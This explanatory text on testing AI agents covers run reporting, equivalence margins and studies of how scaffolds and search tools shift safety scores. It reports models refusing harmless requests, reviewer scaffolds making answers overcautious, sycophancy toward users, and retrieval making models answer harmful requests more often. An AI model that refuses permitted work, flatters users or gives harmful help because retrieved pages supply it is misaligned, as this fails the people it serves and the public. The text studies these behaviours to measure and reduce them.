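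The worst score is also useful, but it means little without the number of runs, since more runs give more chances for a bad one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar average scores over 50 runs (0.930 and 0.924), but their worst scores were 0 and 0.787. Reading the logs can show why such failures happen. In 30 attempts at one task, GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0 of a dataset whose numbering started at 1. It succeeded in the 14 runs where it eventually tried another number and failed in the 16 where it kept repeating the request.

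Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but report safety separately, so that a good average doesn't hide rare disastrous failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping all the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. This approach is more useful to a builder, because an agent that gives consistent answers may still be too overconfident to work unsupervised.

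### What a report must state

Another team can repeat a test only if the report describes everything that could have changed the score.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | the comparison, the main measure and any predictions made before the runs |
| Model | exact version, host, interface, dates of the runs, reasoning setting and temperature |
| Scaffold | version or code, every prompt, the loop, the memory rules, the stopping rule and what happens when a reply contains both a call and an answer |
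| Tools | full definitions, search engine, blocked sites and date limits, and whether each tool was real or simulated |
| Tasks | version, number, method of selection, exclusions and known errors in the answer key |
| Budget | limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and how much the agent used |
| Machine | guaranteed and maximum memory and processing power, timeouts and the number of runs at once |
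| Attempts | runs per task, what the tester reset between them and how many answers the agent could submit |
| Scoring | the program, or the judge's model and prompt, what information it had and how often it agreed with people |
| Technical failures | how many runs failed, which ones the tester repeated and how the score counts the rest |
| Results | successes for each task, success in one try and in all k tries, cost including failures, and error margins that say whether they apply to these tasks or to similar ones |
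| Logs | full trajectories, encrypted if they could leak test answers, and how many the testers read |

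## Testing safety again after adding a scaffold

Developers usually measure safety on the bare model, with questions that test for stereotypes, flattery or harmful advice. Adding a loop, a search tool and a reviewer creates a different system, so the published scores may not apply to it.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether such scores carry over to scaffolded models. Six models from February 2026 answered 2,617 questions directly and in three scaffolds. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main comparisons before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Gringras later added Mistral, and also added a new sycophancy test after noticing that the registered one only tested facts about AI.

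The final count was 60,112 scored answers. Most of the 2,696 excluded answers were sycophancy answers from the wrong Gemini model, so the sycophancy test covers five models.

| Test | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | the right answer about a passage that invites a stereotype, which is often that the passage doesn't say |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | the true answer instead of a common misconception |
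| Sycophancy | 500 | an answer that resists the opinion of the user described in the question |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | answering 375 harmless requests that look harmful, and refusing 125 harmful ones |

The first three tests are multiple choice, and a program reads the chosen letter. Gemini 3 Flash judged the fourth.

The ReAct scaffold had a calculator, a notepad and a text search that covered only the prompt. The models called a tool in about a quarter of the ReAct runs, so this scaffold was often close to a direct call. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call critiqued the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the model could then revise it once. In map-reduce, one call split the task into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the answers.

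### When a difference is small enough to ignore

An ordinary significance test can't show that a scaffold is harmless. If it finds no difference, the test may simply have been too small. *Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to rule out both of these possibilities, where d is the true change in the score:

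d ≤ −Δ and d ≥ +Δ

With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this means checking whether the 90% interval for d lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. Gringras set Δ at 2 percentage points.

Direct calls gave safe answers 75.9% of the time, ReAct 75.1% and the multi-agent scaffold 75.0%. The 90% intervals for the change ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for multi-agent. Both intervals exclude zero, so the small losses are probably real, but both lie within the equivalence margin, so the two scaffolds count as equivalent to direct calls. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure in every 14 questions.

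The averages for the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds look more reassuring than their results on the separate tests. The table shows the change in points from direct calls, and an asterisk marks results that count as equivalent to direct calls.

| | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
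| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

Only four of the 12 changes are equivalent. The average multi-agent change is small because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset about 70% of the loss on BBQ. The averages also depend on how many questions each test contains. If the four tests counted equally, the map-reduce loss would be 5.2 points instead of 7.3.

A lower score doesn't always mean a more harmful system. The multi-agent scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage gives the answer, but raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions whose passage doesn't. The scaffold's critic had apparently made the models too cautious.

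The last test has the opposite problem, because three-quarters of its requests are harmless. A model that never refused anything would score 75%, about the same as the models' average with direct calls (74.5%). Part of the gain with map-reduce comes from models refusing less. GPT-5.2 refused 57.1% of the harmless requests with direct calls and 37.1% with map-reduce. But Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the harmful requests with direct calls and only 83.2% with map-reduce.

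### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Take an invented question in the style of BBQ. Robert and Margaret have both applied for a job at a garage. Who knows little about cars? The options are (A) Robert, (B) not answerable and (C) Margaret. Map-reduce handles it as follows:

1. The first call receives the whole question and writes smaller ones, such as "What does the passage say about each applicant?" and "Who knows little about cars?"
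2. Each worker receives one of these without the options. The second worker now has an open question, and nothing in it suggests that "not answerable" is a possible reply.
3. The final call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks a letter. If a worker has already named Margaret, the final call may follow it.

Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts to the first call, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts to workers.

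Gringras tested whether this loss mattered by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
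| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Together, the models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and recovered 103 of them, about 60%. Llama 4 recovered none. The missing options probably explain much of the loss on these two tests, although the added instruction may have helped too. A small comparison on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek also supports this explanation. Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a LangChain version whose workers saw the original question lost 4.

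Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When the models reasoned at length without splitting the task, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

### The same question in two forms

Because of the lost answer options, Gringras tested question format separately. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and as open questions, and the test collected 4,400 answers in all. The MMLU multiple-choice exam and a set of facts about AI, neither of which measures safety, served as comparisons.

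| Percent safe or correct | Multiple choice | Open question | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The format alone moved the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The models' weights stayed the same, so the gap came from a change in measurement. The formats differed in whether the prompt included a flattering or false option, and in grading, since a program read the multiple-choice letters and Gemini 3 Flash judged the open answers. Changing the format can also change how models rank. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in multiple choice (57.1% against 42.1%), but less often in open questions (60.0% against 75.0%).

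Some of the gap could come from a lenient judge. Another model checked the verdicts on 30 of the open BBQ answers and found none that were lenient, but no person rescored the open answers blind.

These figures can't be subtracted from the map-reduce loss. Open questions raised BBQ scores, but map-reduce lowered them and raised DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions from 2.7% to 28.9%. Every call in the format experiment also received the complete question, while map-reduce workers received only fragments. The final map-reduce call then had to match the workers' answers to options the workers had never been given.

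### Opposite movements behind one average

On sycophancy, map-reduce appears to do nothing. The average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion went from 33.8% to 34.2%.

| Percent of answers that resisted | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
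| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. A builder who relied on the average would badly misjudge either model. Search can also have opposite effects on different models, as in WILDSEEK, where it raised Claude's sycophancy and lowered Gemini's.

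Gringras looked for an explanation in the workers' questions. When the questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Opus repeated such details on half the items and Llama 4 on a quarter. But DeepSeek repeated them most often and lost only 4.2 points. Gringras also did this analysis after seeing the results, so the repetition is only a possible cause that needs further testing.

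### What these scores leave out

The four tests use bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal as proxies for safety. They can't show whether a scaffold makes a model more useful for building weapons or more likely to deceive its developers. No scaffold in the main experiment searched the web, so the small effect of ReAct is weak evidence about search agents.

Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is smaller but still 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model. A configuration error limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed scaffolds 2,048.

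### Does search access weaken refusals?

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested five small models, including GPT-4o mini, without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. The bare models refused an average of 97% of one set of harmful requests. Refusals fell to 80% with Wikipedia, and to 78% and 83% with two web agents. On a second set, they fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia, and to 61% and 60% with the web agents. The agents also gave more stereotyped answers on the bias benchmark BBQ, where the average score fell from 4.4 out of 5 to between 3.0 and 3.2.

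Nearly all of the drop in safety had already happened once agents had access to Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe safety as declining with broader access. In a further experiment with one model, most of the effect appeared after a single retrieved document. Instructions to consider ethics before searching and answering restored some refusals, though usually not all. The experiment lacks a version with the agent's instructions but no search, so the instruction to search and summarise may have weakened refusals more than the documents did.

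It also reports a null result on 250 harmless requests, for which Llama 3.2 scored 4.39 out of 5 for safety without search and 4.45 with it. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 90% interval for the change of roughly −0.08 to +0.20, so search is unlikely to have lowered the model's safety score on these requests by more than a tenth of a point.

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested both an agent that could choose whether to search and a system that retrieved documents for every request. Both searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test that received harmful answers, averaged over three runs.

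| | Bare model | Agent that may search | Retrieval for every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3 | 52.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 27.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8 | 7.9 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 11.4 |

The 14-billion-parameter agent was no more harmful than its bare model. On requests disguised with tricks such as role-play, the agents' rates of harmful answers were within about 2 percentage points of the bare models' rates, probably because these requests already got harmful answers more than half the time without search.

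Training a 7-billion-parameter agent only to answer factual questions raised its rate of unsafe answers from 27.3% to 36.3%. Blocking its unsafe queries lowered the rate only to 31.1%. When Zhan and colleagues also rewarded safe queries and safe, helpful answers during training, the rate fell to 0.2% with no loss of accuracy on the factual tests.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about the effect of the documents themselves. It skipped the search step and put chosen Wikipedia pages in the prompt, alongside 346 harmful questions. Averaged over five open models, the share of answers that correctly gave the harmful information was 17% with no documents, 66% when a page contained the answer, 12% with pages on the same topic that lacked the answer, and 2% with random pages. On average, therefore, adding documents raised this share only when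 they contained the answer. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception, as it gave more harmful replies with the same-topic pages than with no documents.

The 2% is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. With random pages, the models often declined because the documents didn't contain the answer, and that kind of refusal disappears once a search finds the right page. A tester should therefore record whether a model was unwilling to answer or lacked the information. The results also depend on which safety classifier judges the answers. One flagged 24.0% of the answers about cyberattacks, and another flagged 4.2% of the same answers.

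Bare-model scores are still useful for choosing a model. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that models ranked mostly the same with and without retrieval. But of the five models Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, Qwen2.5-7B was the third safest when given no documents and the least safe when given a page that contained the answer. These search experiments used only small or old models, so they can't show how much search weakens refusals in a current leading model.

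### Which tests to repeat after a change

Gringras recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold, using both question formats, and checking which instructions reach every call. Repeating every safety test after every edit would be expensive, so a builder can first find out what the edit changes:

1. Run about 20 saved questions through the old and new versions and compare the full text of every model call. Look for missing options, safety instructions or parts of the question, and for new material such as web pages or details about the user. Fix accidental losses before testing anything else.
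2. Choose the tests from the table below.
3. Set a margin for each test in advance, and run the old version twice to measure chance variation.
4. Run both versions on the same questions, with the same format and grader, and report each model and test separately.
5. Accept the change if the 90% interval lies inside the margin. If the interval lies entirely beyond the margin on the unsafe side, reject the change. Otherwise, run more questions or treat the change as unsafe.

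| What changed | Tests to repeat | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A search tool or document source | harmful requests, harmless lookalikes, bias and sycophancy | harmful queries, and refusals that vanish when a page has the answer |
| A role prompt or a reviewer | over-refusal and bias, including questions with a clear answer | "can't be determined" when the text does determine it |
| A loop that splits, summarises or shortens text | all of them, in both question formats | anything lost between calls |
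| A tool that can act, such as one that sends email | harmful tasks in a simulated environment | actions taken before or despite a refusal |
| The model or its reasoning setting | all of them | opposite movements on different tests |
| Only the grader or the question format | none, but regrade the saved answers or rerun the old version | a new baseline |

A scaffold's instructions can change safety scores even when the number of calls stays the same. In another of Gringras's experiments, three versions of a scaffold made the same four calls with different instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, while aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered them by 2.3 to 22.0 points, depending on the model.

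A search agent's queries need their own safety score, because the agent can search for something dangerous and then refuse to answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) rates refusal, answer safety and query safety on separate five-point scales. Harmless requests need testing too, since *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models refusing them when the retrieved text contains harmful material. Testing with saved pages instead of live search avoids sending harmful queries to an outside company.

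The margin determines the cost. If q is the share of questions whose verdict differs between the two versions, and the true change is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about this many questions:

n = 8.6 × q / Δ²

The two verdicts differed in 14.8% of Gringras's paired comparisons. At that rate, testing against a margin of 2 percentage points takes about 3,200 questions, and a margin of 5 points takes about 500. For severe harms, an absolute limit makes more sense than a margin. If an agent gives no harmful answer to 300 independent requests, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1%.

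For the small search agent, adding the fact-checking reviewer would call for the over-refusal and bias tests. Adding a second search engine would call for those tests and the harmful requests, with some saved pages that contain the answers. Raising the page timeout from 15 to 20 seconds doesn't change the prompts or tools, so the comparison of 20 saved questions should be enough.
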